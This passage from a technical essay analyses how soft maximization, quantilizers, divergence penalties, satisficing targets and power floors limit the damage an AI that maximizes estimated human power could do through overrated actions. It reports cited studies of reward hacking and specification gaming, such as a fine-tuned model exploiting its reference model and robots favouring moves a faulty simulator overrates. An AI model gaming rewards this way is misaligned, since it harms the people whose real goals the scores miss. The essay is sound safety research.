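Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy, before training favors some over others, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were 1 in a million and the factor 10, the chance would be at most 1 in 100,000. They argue on theoretical grounds that both numbers are small, mainly because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

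#### When several answers would come true

When a prediction influences its own outcome (performativity), even an honest predictor may have to choose among several accurate answers. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed. Announcing 10% or 90% would make that the true probability, and so would announcing 80%, though only precariously. By picking one, the predictor sets the startup's chance of success for reasons that the question did not supply.

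Heitzig and Potham suggest counterfactual questions as a possible way to deal with performativity. In the simplest form, someone asks how likely success is if nobody ever learns the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder does read the answer, so the question describes a world that doesn't exist.

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set should contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted any part of it as their view and acted on it. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between sets. If the answer has to be an interval, then under mild conditions it runs from the probability without any announcement to the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would lead to. In the startup example, the probability without an announcement is 40%. This is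 below the precarious value of 80%, so repeated asking leads down to 10%, and the answer is 10% to 40%. A variant that includes all self-fulfilling values gives 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which is better.

An AI can't learn from either answer how much power the founder has. With ζ = 2, a goal with a capability of 0.9 counts 81 times as much as one with a capability of 0.1, a difference of 6.3 bits if the founder has only that goal. An AI that used the top of every range would favor the actions with the widest ranges, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. For decisions about harm, Heitzig suggests the cautious choice of using the highest probability of harm in the set.

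Strong feedback also makes predictions hard to check. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies methods that report a set of likely outcomes and guarantee how often the set will contain the real one. L measures how strongly outcomes shift when the prediction shifts. If L is 1 or more, no method can give this guarantee in all such situations without sometimes reporting a useless set. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.9 requires about a hundred times as much data as L = 0.

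#### Honest mistakes

Bengio and colleagues do not cover harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, or the safety of agents that others build on the predictor. These two exclusions matter most for an AI that maximizes human power, because it would be such an agent and the optimizer's curse works through honest mistakes. An exact posterior with a correct prior would remove the average disappointment, because it would shrink uncertain estimates. But the predictor only approximates the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize every hazard.

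The argument that dangerous predictors are rare does not rule out traps, because it concerns harms that need many coordinated errors, while a trap needs only one. A disinterested predictor that had nothing like the trap in its training data may rate it at +10 bits by mistake, and an AI that compares 100,000 actions will almost certainly find it.

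## Soft maximization: choosing better-looking actions more often, not always

Heitzig and Potham do not want their AI to take the highest-rated action every time. It chooses at random, and the probability of each action is proportional to

2^(β_r · Q)

Here Q is the action's rating in bits of long-term human power, and β_r is the degree of maximization. At β_r = 0 all actions are equally likely, and an infinite β_r gives hard maximization. At β_r = 5, an action rated one bit better than another is 32 times as likely, and one rated two bits better is 1,024 times as likely.

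The 2025 paper writes the same rule as (−Q′)^(−β_r). Q′ is negative, and −Q′ is the total shortfall in human power that the AI expects after the action, with later moments discounted. Q is minus the base-2 logarithm of that total, plus a constant that is the same for every action. Raising the total to the power −β_r therefore gives 2^(β_r · Q), up to a factor that is also the same for every action. An action with half the expected shortfall of another is one bit better and 2^β_r times as likely to be chosen.

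Heitzig and Potham present setting β_r as a trade-off. If β_r is too low, the AI often takes actions that it correctly rates as disempowering. If it is too high, the AI takes actions that only seem empowering because its model is wrong or its metric misses part of what power is. The 2025 paper adds that some randomness lets the AI explore and improve its world model. Randomness also keeps small errors from having large effects. Under hard maximization, an error of 0.1 bits can switch the AI from one action to another, while at β_r = 5 the same error changes the odds between them by a factor of about 1.4.

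The rule can also be interpreted as maximizing the average rating of the AI's actions minus a penalty for departing from some reference distribution, measured by KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) starts from the known solution to this problem, which multiplies each action's reference probability by an exponential function of its rating. Heitzig and Potham's rule is the special case in which the reference distribution makes all available actions equally likely. A low β_r therefore keeps the AI close to acting at random, so it is only as safe as random action.

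### What softness buys when the errors are normal

Suppose many actions are equally good and the errors in their ratings are normal with standard deviation σ. The share of actions with error x is proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²), and the soft rule multiplies it by 2^(β_r · x), which equals exp(β_r · ln 2 · x). Completing the square shows that the product is another normal curve of the same width, centered on

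(β_r · ln 2) · σ²

This is the average overestimate of the chosen action. The formula holds only while the set contains actions with errors that large. Among n actions, the largest error is near σ√(2 ln n), so the formula fails when β_r approaches √(2 ln n)/(σ ln 2). For 1,000 actions and σ = 1 bit, that is about 5.4. Beyond this point, a few top-rated actions get most of the probability, and the AI behaves much like a hard maximizer. Physicists call this change the freezing transition of the random energy model, and *Phase Transitions in Learning Driven by Extremal Data* (2026) applies it to soft weights like these.

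The next table gives the average overestimate for 1,000 equally good actions.

| Error σ | β_r = 1 | β_r = 5 | Hard maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.9 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 1 bit | 0.7 bits | 2.8 bits | 3.2 bits |
| 2 bits | 2.8 bits | 6.3 bits | 6.5 bits |

Setting β_r = 5 roughly halves the overestimate when σ = 0.5 bits but hardly reduces it when σ = 2 bits, so the same setting gives less protection the worse the model is.

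A smaller overestimate does not mean a better choice. If the true effects also vary normally, the expected true effect of any action is the same fraction k of its estimated gain, however the AI uses the estimates to choose. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this share for the top-scoring candidate and notes that animal and plant breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. With 1,000 actions and a standard deviation of 1 bit for both effects and errors, half of the estimated gain is real at every β_r:

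- Hard maximization has an estimated gain of 4.6 bits and a true gain of 2.3 bits.
- At β_r = 5, the estimated gain is 4.3 bits and the true gain 2.2 bits.
- At β_r = 1, the estimated gain is 1.4 bits and the true gain 0.7 bits.

Moving from hard maximization to β_r = 1 removes 70% of the overestimate and 70% of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for questions with two possible answers. When the scorers' errors are normal, accuracy rises toward its maximum as the higher-scored answer is chosen more consistently. Suppose the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's has a mean and standard deviation of 1. Always taking the higher-scored answer is then right 84% of the time, while choosing softly, with odds of exp(difference), is right about 70% of the time. If errors are normal, independent and equally large, choosing softly makes choices worse on average, and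 its only benefit is a smaller disappointment.

### One badly overrated action

Softness is meant for worse errors than these. In the earlier trap example, the AI rates one action in 10,000 at +10 bits although it costs people 5, and correctly rates all others at 0. If the AI chooses softly from all 10,000, the probability of the trap is

2^(10 · β_r) / (2^(10 · β_r) + 9,999)

This probability is 9% at β_r = 1 and 99% at β_r = 2. It passes one half at β_r = 1.33, where the trap's extra weight makes up for its rarity. The β_r at which this happens depends on how overrated the trap is, as the next table shows.

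| Trap's rating | β_r = 0.5 | β_r = 1 | β_r = 2 | β_r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.06% | 0.3% | 9% | almost 100% |
| 10 bits | 0.3% | 9% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 15 bits | 2% | 77% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 20 bits | 9% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

As β_r rises, protection collapses within a narrow range rather than fading gradually. A designer would have to know the size of the model's worst error to locate that range. At β_r = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, a trap this rare dominates the AI's choices once its rating exceeds about 2.7 bits.

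Whether the average overestimate has a limit also depends on the shape of the errors. With normal errors, it is at most (β_r · ln 2) · σ², however many actions there are. With Laplace errors and a standard deviation of 1 bit, a limit exists only if β_r is below about 2. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, there is no limit for any positive β_r, so with enough actions even an AI that maximizes very softly ends up choosing by error. Kwa and colleagues proved this failure for KL penalties, which lead to the same rule for choosing actions.

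A low β_r also gives up nearly all of the benefit. If we add the good actions from the earlier example, one in 1,000, each truly worth 3 bits and rated correctly, the best possible β_r is about 0.12, and the average true effect is 0.003 bits. An AI that samples 1,400 actions at random and takes the best-rated one achieves 1.3 bits in the same world. The soft rule does worse because it responds to the size of a rating. Under it, a trap rated at 10 bits outweighs a good action rated at 3 bits by a factor of 2^(7 · β_r), while the sampling AI chooses a trap over a good action only if the trap is in its sample.

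Other soft rules depend less on the size of the ratings. The 2025 supplement mentions a version that divides all ratings by the gap between the best and the worst, so that the best action is never more than e^β_r times as likely as the worst. At β_r = 5, the AI would take the trap about 1.5% of the time. But the trap's high rating widens the gap, which makes a good action only 4.5 times as likely as a useless one, so the AI nearly always does something useless. Replacing each rating by its rank works better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) converts scores to percentiles before applying a soft rule. In the example with traps and good actions, a soft choice by percentile can again achieve about 1.3 bits, but only at the right setting.

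Softness also gives some protection against flaws in the metric. In the earlier example, a person has ten options divided between work and private life, and the metric counts only those at work. If the AI can put between 1 and 9 of the ten at work, hard maximization leaves the person with 3.2 bits of true power. On average, soft maximization with β_r = 5 leaves 3.7 bits and a random choice leaves 4.1. The best division leaves 4.6. Softness protects the person by making the AI optimize the metric less, so here it can't do better than a random choice.

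### Harm from the randomness itself

A soft maximizer will sometimes take actions that it correctly rates as bad. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this in the 2025 supplement with an AI that opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls one aspect of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The AI gives the person the switches they can read, which increases the person's power, and keeps the rest. Suppose some switches destroy the world, and their share rises from box to box. With a finite β_r, the AI has some chance of flipping one of them. At some point this risk outweighs the benefit of more switches, and the AI does better to leave the next box closed. A lower β_r makes this point come earlier, but also makes the AI more likely to open the box anyway.

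Heitzig and Potham suggest using two values of β_r. The AI would calculate its ratings as if it would later choose with a low β_r, which makes it wary of its own mistakes, but act with a higher β_r, which makes mistakes rarer. This works for the boxes because the AI can avoid the danger by leaving them closed, but it can backfire when the danger is always within reach.

Suppose a person has 10 bits of power, and at every step the AI can either leave things as they are or take a ruinous action that reduces the person to 0 bits for good. Let γ_r = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1. The two situations are 10 bits apart, so at β_r = 1 one might expect the AI to take the ruinous action about once in 1,000 steps. But its ratings allow for its own later choices. If it is likely to ruin the person later anyway, holding back now achieves less. That makes the ruinous action more likely, which lowers the value of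 holding back still further. Let p be the chance of the ruinous action at each step, and s the expected shortfall after holding back, as a fraction of the shortfall after ruin. They have to satisfy

p = s / (1 + s)

s = 0.00001 + 0.99 · [p + (1 − p) · s]

The only solution with positive values is s ≈ 0.98 and p ≈ 49%, so the AI chooses almost at random at every step. If it plans with β_r = 1 but acts with β_r = 5, the two actions' ratings differ by only 0.03 bits, and it still takes the ruinous one 47% of the time. Using β_r = 5 for both planning and acting reduces that chance to less than one in a trillion, provided the AI calculates its ratings backward from a final state. If the planning and acting values are equal, they must exceed about 1.85 for the AI to be safe in this example.

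Long tasks create another difficulty. Each step may change the rating very little, so no single β_r makes the AI both efficient in small steps and safe from large errors. Suppose the AI is ten steps away from unlocking a door that will permanently double a person's options. A step in the wrong direction delays this by two steps, which lowers the rating by only 0.02 bits if γ_r = 0.99. At β_r = 5, a step toward the door is then just 8% more likely than a step away from it. Making it ten times as likely would require a β_r of about 140. At that value, the AI would usually choose a single trap among 10,000 actions if the trap's rating were only 0.1 bits above the rest.

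Effects far in the future lose influence in the same way. Heitzig and Potham note that a delay that discounts all capabilities alike doesn't change the rule's choice probabilities, since it lowers every rating by the same number of bits. But the ratings also count the power people have during the delay. If one of two actions doubles a person's options from the next step on, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose it as the other at β_r = 5. If the doubling comes 100 steps later, the AI is only 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

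### How actions are counted

The soft rule gives every action on the list its own share of the probability, so the result depends on how the list divides up the possible actions. Suppose doing nothing is the best option and 999 other actions are each one bit worse. The AI chooses to do nothing 0.2% of the time at β_r = 1, about 3% of the time at β_r = 5, and about half the time at β_r = 10. Hard maximization would always choose to do nothing in this case.

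Listing an action in m equivalent versions has the same effect as raising its rating by log₂(m)/β_r bits. If a harmful message can be worded in 1,000 ways and a helpful message in only one, the harmful message gains about 10 bits at β_r = 1 and 2 bits at β_r = 5. For an AI that controls a machine, measuring the machine's movements in finer steps could change what the AI tends to do.

A non-uniform reference distribution could correct this by dividing one action's probability among all its versions, but someone would have to choose that distribution. Language models come with one, because they learned from human writing which answers are usual. Quantilizers also depend on such a base distribution.

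### The gridworld test

In the gridworld experiment, the robot used soft maximization and learned to unlock the door in all five runs. Heitzig and Potham gradually raised β_r to 5 during training. The main text gives the starting value as 1, but the table of settings gives it as 0.1. The early randomness let the robot explore, and a bonus also rewarded it for trying new things.

The robot learned in the same world it acted in, so its success does not show whether softness protects against model error. Heitzig and Potham also tested only one final value of β_r and did not compare the robot with a hard maximizer. Since fetching the key did help, a hard maximizer with accurate ratings would have fetched it too. The experiment also included only one human, so it could not test how errors about different people combine.

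Heitzig and Potham describe the robot's route as near-optimal. The calculation about the door suggests a less direct route, since with β_r = 5 and exact ratings the robot would step back almost as often as forward. The learned ratings for the two steps may have been further apart than exact ones would be.

### Tests with faulty scores

Better evidence comes from work on language models and robots. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a method that samples n answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. (Its parameter λ is a temperature, so a small λ means hard selection, the reverse of β_r.) Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true quality of the chosen answers changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. For soft selection, the best setting is where score and true quality are uncorrelated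 among the answers the method is likely to choose. Up to that point, higher-scored answers are still better on average, so stronger selection helps.

In one experiment, a language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The score was correct except for the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, well-chosen soft selection gave about 10% more true quality than taking the highest score, starting at around 50 samples. A second experiment trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger one. Soft selection again reached the highest true quality, without declining afterward, but if a higher score always meant lower true quality, it was best not to select at all.

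*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model, where error is lowest at an intermediate amount of randomness, and that amount increases as the score gets further from the truth.

Finding that best setting requires examples whose true quality is known, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting from a more expensive reward model. No such model exists for human power, which depends mostly on goals people don't have. And if the examples happened to contain no trap, the resulting β_r would be too high.

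The closest test to the case of a faulty world model comes from *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A robot policy proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, while the robot acted in a correct one. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the number of proposals from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen movement from 0.12 to 0.20, but its true score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below.

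They then compared hard and soft selection among 75 proposals, with 600 runs for each setting. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3% of runs.

| Error in the simulator | Hard selection: safe completion / violations | Soft selection: safe completion / violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |
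| Noise in object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |

The soft result in each row uses a different degree of maximization (16, 8 and 2 on the study's own scale). Khattar and colleagues call the benefit modest. Very soft selection lost most of the improvement over no selection.

Even this modest benefit is uncertain. If the runs are independent, the difference between two completion rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so improvements of 4.3 and 4.4 points could be partly luck. The researchers also tried four degrees of softness, and picking the best of several noisy results is subject to the optimizer's curse. With the arm errors, soft selection in the faulty simulator achieved more safe completions than the 49.8% that hard selection achieved in a perfect one, which protection from simulator errors alone would not explain.

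The settings were also less soft than they may sound. At a setting of 16, a proposal scoring one standard deviation higher than another was about 9 million times as likely to be chosen, so the robot chose at random only among proposals with nearly equal scores. This rule could not protect it from a movement that the simulator greatly overrated.

Khattar and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' method, which uses examples with known true scores to adjust how much each score counts. When the arm responded too strongly, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50 in the hardest group of tasks near people, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% across all the test tasks. When the arm responded too weakly, safe completions fell from 54.2% to 48.8%.

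## Quantilizers, targets and floors: limiting how hard the AI selects

Soft maximization breaks down when the AI greatly overrates an action, because the action's probability grows with its rating. A quantilizer uses the ratings only to put actions in order, so an action rated far above the rest has no advantage over one that barely makes the cut. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this design in a 2016 paper. It works as follows:

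1. The designers choose a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability D(a) and which they consider reasonably safe.
2. The AI estimates each action's effect on human power and sorts the actions from best to worst.
3. Starting at the top, it adds up the base probabilities until they reach a chosen fraction q.
4. It picks one of the actions counted so far at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

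The AI takes each action in the top fraction q of the base distribution with probability D(a)/q, and all others with probability zero. If the last action would take the total base probability above q, it gets only the remaining probability. With q = 1 the AI follows the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it takes the highest-rated action that has a nonzero probability under the base distribution. An AI can approximate a 1% quantilizer by drawing 10,000 actions from D and picking at random among the 100 it rates highest.

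### The bound

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the bits of power people lose. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that this factor is 10 for q = 10% and 100 for q = 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the costs are.

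No other rule with the same guarantee reaches a higher average estimate. Suppose that action a has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0. The guarantee then limits the probability of a to D(a)/q, and the same argument applies to every action. Under these limits, an AI gets the highest average estimate by giving the top-rated actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

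In the earlier trap example, if the base distribution makes all 10,000 actions equally likely, a 1% quantilizer picks at random among the 100 highest-rated actions. It therefore takes the trap 1% of the time, however high the trap's rating. Under soft maximization with β_r = 1, the risk climbs from 0.3% at a rating of 5 bits to 99% at 20 bits.

A quantilizer can also be useful in this world. If we add the good actions from the earlier example (one in 1,000, each worth 3 bits), the best q is 0.11%, just enough to cover the good actions and the traps. The AI then takes a trap 9% of the time, but people gain 2.3 bits on average, compared with 1.3 bits for best-of-n with the best choice of n. At q = 1% they gain only 0.25 bits, and when q is below about 0.027% they lose power on average. To set q well, a designer has to know roughly how common good actions and traps are.

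### When the guarantee is worth having

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the bound in terms of errors. If the AI never underestimates an action, and overestimates actions by k on average across the base distribution, then the average true effect of its choice is at least its average estimate minus k/q. In the trap example, k is 0.0015 bits and the 1% quantilizer's average estimate is 0.1 bits. The bound is therefore 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 bits, which equals the actual average effect on people's power.

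A quantilizer protects people from rare, extreme errors but does little to reduce the optimizer's curse from ordinary noise. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 bit, overestimates average 0.4 bits across the base distribution, counting underestimates as zero, so at q = 1% the guarantee only limits the average overestimate to 40 bits. The actual average is about 2.7 bits if all actions are equally good, which is not much better than the 3.2 bits for hard maximization among 1,000 actions.

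A quantilizer can also overestimate its choice when the AI's errors average zero. Suppose the AI rates one action in 10,000 at 100 bits too high and another one in 10,000 at 100 bits too low. A 1% quantilizer takes the overrated action 1% of the time and never takes the underrated one, so it overestimates its choice by 1 bit on average. Carey proves that if errors have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If only overestimates are limited in size, either imitation or hard maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

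In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that such limits are generally unrealistic, since actions can do astronomical good or harm. An AI that manages human power would be close to the case without limits.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three games where the AI's score differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a simulated robot scored points for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep moving without falling. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the real aim than agents trained to maximize the score. But only a 1% quantilizer in the robot game clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three in which the guarantee holds.

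### Finding a safe base distribution

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely fine even if nobody has inspected the apples, but someone has to know that the heap is mostly good. For an AI that manages human power, there are three obvious candidates for the heap.

**Human behavior.** MIRI describes a quantilizer based on what people would do as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. If people do something ruinous once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer may do it once in 10,000, and an AI may also make far more decisions than a person. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects. The good effects may balance the bad ones in the base distribution, but the bound multiplies only the bad ones.

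If the base distribution is an earlier version of the AI that has made a million decisions without serious harm, we can be 95% confident that it does serious harm less than about 3 times in a million decisions. Quantilizing at q = 1% can make harm up to 100 times as likely, so the limit for the new policy is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows a 95% chance of serious harm over 10,000 decisions. If each version then becomes the base distribution for the next, these factors multiply, and three rounds at q = 10% can make a harmful action 1,000 times as likely as it was at first.

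**Inaction.** If the base distribution always does nothing, so does the quantilizer. Mixing in other actions 1% of the time doesn't help, because a 1% quantilizer can put all its probability on those actions. Inaction can also harm people who have come to depend on the AI.

A uniform base distribution, which treats all actions or outcomes as equally likely, is no safer by default. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers with this base distribution, among other decision rules.

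Whether a quantilizer can do much good depends on how common helpful actions are compared with harmful ones the AI rates just as highly. If people would find some valuable invention once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in 10 million. A designer could lower q to two in a billion so that the AI finds the invention half the time, but the bound then allows 500 million times the base distribution's expected harm. That much amplification is acceptable only if highly rated harmful actions are much rarer than the invention.

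### Many decisions, and plans made of harmless steps

An AI with a 1% chance of taking a trap on each decision has a 63% chance of taking at least one over 100 decisions. If it sampled from the base distribution without any selection, its risk over those 100 decisions would be about 1%, so a designer who wanted to keep the total risk at 1% would have to set q = 1 and give up selection.

Harm can also come from a combination of steps. Suppose an AI decides, for each of ten tasks, whether to take it over or leave it to people. The base distribution gives each option a probability of one half, and the AI rates taking over slightly higher each time. Losing one task hardly matters, but people who lose all ten can no longer manage without the AI. Under the base distribution, they lose all ten once in 1,024 cases. A quantilizer with q = 50% that decides on each task separately takes over all ten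 every time, so the expected harm rises by a factor of 1,024 instead of 2.

The AI can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans. With q = 50%, it chooses the plan that takes over everything with probability at most 2 in 1,024. But quantilizing over plans does not help against traps. About 1% of 100-step plans drawn from the base distribution contain a trap, and the AI rates those plans highest, so a 1% quantilizer over plans almost always picks one. The expected number of traps is about one whether the AI quantilizes over plans or over single actions. Quantilizing over plans also requires a base distribution over everything the AI might do in the long run, which is harder to specify and check than a distribution over single actions.

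### Limits on divergence from a trusted policy

The KL penalties described earlier limit a policy's average divergence from a trusted policy, not the probability of each action, so a few actions can still become enormously more likely. In the earlier example of Kwa and colleagues' result, a policy raised the probability of an extreme error from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁴ with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. A 1% quantilizer could have raised it to at most 10⁻¹⁴.

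Another measure, χ² divergence, squares each change in probability and divides the square by the original probability. The same change in policy has a χ² divergence of about 100 million, so even a very loose limit would rule it out. More generally, if the errors have a standard deviation of σ under the trusted policy, a χ² limit of C means changing the policy can raise the average error by at most σ · √C. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared several penalties in five environments and found that χ² often prevented exploitation of a faulty reward better than KL. Limiting changes in the situations the AI brings about also worked better than limiting changes in its actions. In a task of controlling a patient's glucose, for example, the better penalty applied to the distribution of glucose levels.

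No penalty can help if a real improvement is about as unusual as an exploit. Suppose the AI rates a good policy at +2 bits and an exploit at +10 bits, and the good policy's divergence from the safe policy is 4 while the exploit's is 5. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty per unit of divergence is below 0.5 bits, and beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 8 bits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable penalty in four small gridworlds, with two kinds of policy and two measures of divergence. In 9 of the 16 combinations, no suitable penalty existed in any of ten training runs.

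The designer can also cap the estimates themselves. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that when an uncapped reward was used to select strongly among a language model's answers, their scores rose but GPT-4 judged them to be worse. A tight cap on the reward prevented this. In the example with traps and good actions, capping all ratings at 3 bits lets soft maximization with β_r = 5 achieve 2.2 bits, whereas without a cap it nearly always takes the trap. The designer has to know how good the best real actions are, since a cap below that level would hide their advantage and a cap above it would favor the traps.

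#### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

In practice, the trusted policy is usually a model trained to predict what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model does not guarantee acting as people would. A careful predictor can't rule out everything that people would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. An AI that seeks high reward can then make those actions more likely.

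The problem is worst in new situations. Consider the hypothesis that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then start maximizing the AI's reward. Data from before the event can't count against this hypothesis, because it and the normal hypothesis predict the same behavior until then. An ideal predictor therefore discounts it only for being more complicated. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the predictor gives this hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. An AI that makes the switch uses up at most 20 bits of KL divergence over its whole lifetime, however much training data the predictor had. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

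A 1% quantilizer that uses this predictor as its base distribution is also vulnerable. If it chooses once among lifetime plans, it could make the switch only about 100 times as likely, which would raise the probability to one in 10,000. If it chooses separately at each step, it can multiply the probability by up to 100 each time, so four steps could be enough to make the switch nearly certain.

Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model while penalizing its divergence from Mixtral, an openly available model. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability, and the fine-tuned model exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead a predictor that asks for help when it is unsure what people would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but it requires too much computation to run exactly, and they could not test it. With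 this method, an AI that manages human power would ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, where its estimates of power are least reliable.

### Targets instead of maxima

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough and doesn't look for the best one. In the example with traps and good actions, an AI that picks at random among all actions rated at 3 bits or more does as well as the best quantilizer. However, a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to reach a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. The reply is weaker if the base distribution describes people who routinely hand tasks to AI agents.

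Heitzig's research group has worked on designs in which the AI pursues a target, called an aspiration. In the forum post *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig argues that no powerful AI should optimize any objective, because nobody can specify human welfare precisely. Heitzig counts quantilizers as optimizers. Softly maximizing human power is also optimization by this standard, so Heitzig's later proposal with Potham departs from the agenda.

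In these designs, a person sets an interval for the expected total reward, and the AI looks for a policy whose expected total lies anywhere within it. In outline, a planner can do this as follows:

1. For each action, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that is still possible after it.
2. Choose an action, at random if necessary, so that the expected total falls within the interval. For example, taking an action worth 4 bits a quarter of the time, and otherwise one worth nothing, gives an average of 1 bit.
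3. After each step, set a new target for the rest of the task and repeat.

A common objection is that a satisficer might still maximize its probability of success. Heitzig answered that the target includes a desired probability of success well below 100%, so the AI has no reason to make success ever more certain. Commenters also objected that any behavior can be described as maximizing some function. Heitzig replied that what matters is whether the AI chose its behavior by searching for a maximum. Another objection is that a capable agent with the wrong goals is dangerous even if it doesn't maximize. Heitzig responded that giving up maximization is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

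A target reduces the ordinary optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with 100 actions, where half of the estimated gain is real, choosing an action rated 2 bits above average instead of the highest-rated one reduces the disappointment from 1.8 bits to 1, but also reduces the true gain.

If a target requires every action's rating to lie between 2 and 4 bits, the AI never takes a trap rated at 10 bits. But Heitzig's interval applies to the average rating, so an AI with a target of 1 bit can meet it by taking the trap 10% of the time and otherwise doing nothing, which reduces people's power by half a bit on average. The AI therefore needs another rule for choosing among the policies that meet the target. Heitzig's group favors explicit safety criteria over plain randomization.

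### Floors under human power

Human power can also serve as a limit on an AI that pursues something else. Heitzig and Potham suggest in 2026 that an AI could assist a particular person as long as its actions don't reduce everyone's power in the long run. Their permissibility condition allows an action in state s only if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−η·P(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

The left side is the expected total shortfall in human power after the action, with later moments discounted. The right side is that total if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. Suppose P is 10 bits, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99. An action that would permanently raise P to 11 bits is then permissible only if its risk of permanently reducing P to 0 is below about 1 in 2,000.

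A floor is a useful addition to soft maximization. In the earlier example where a person has 10 bits of power, a soft maximizer with β_r = 1 took a ruinous action 49% of the time even though it knew the action was ruinous. The floor rules this action out, provided the AI assumes in its calculations that it will also respect the floor later.

But the AI checks the floor with the same estimates it uses for everything else, so a trap that reduces people's power by 5 bits passes easily if the AI estimates its effect at +10 bits. How much this matters depends on what the AI maximizes among the permitted actions. The next table compares three possibilities under a simplified floor that permits any action with an estimated power effect of at least zero. The middle column assumes 1,000 actions, with true effects and errors that are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation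 of 1 bit. The last column uses the trap example.

| What the AI maximizes within the floor | Average true effect with normal errors | Chance of taking the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to human power | +0.6 bits | 0.01% |
| Estimated human power | +2.3 bits | 100% |
| Something that increases as people lose power | −1.8 bits | 100% |

If the other goal is unrelated to human power, only the check itself favors overestimated actions, though a quarter of the permitted actions still reduce human power. If the AI maximizes estimated power, the floor changes nothing, because the highest-rated action passes whenever any action does. The last row is the most worrying for an AI that assists one person, since that person may gain at others' expense. The floor would prevent any loss if the estimates were perfect, but when they contain errors, the AI finds the most harmful action that passes.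 Searching a million actions instead of 1,000 raises the average loss from 1.8 to about 3.1 bits.

The condition also compares an action with the present rather than with what would happen otherwise. If people's power is about to rise by one bit anyway, the condition permits an action that cancels the gain. If power is about to fall whatever the AI does, no action is permissible, and Heitzig and Potham do not specify what the AI should do then.

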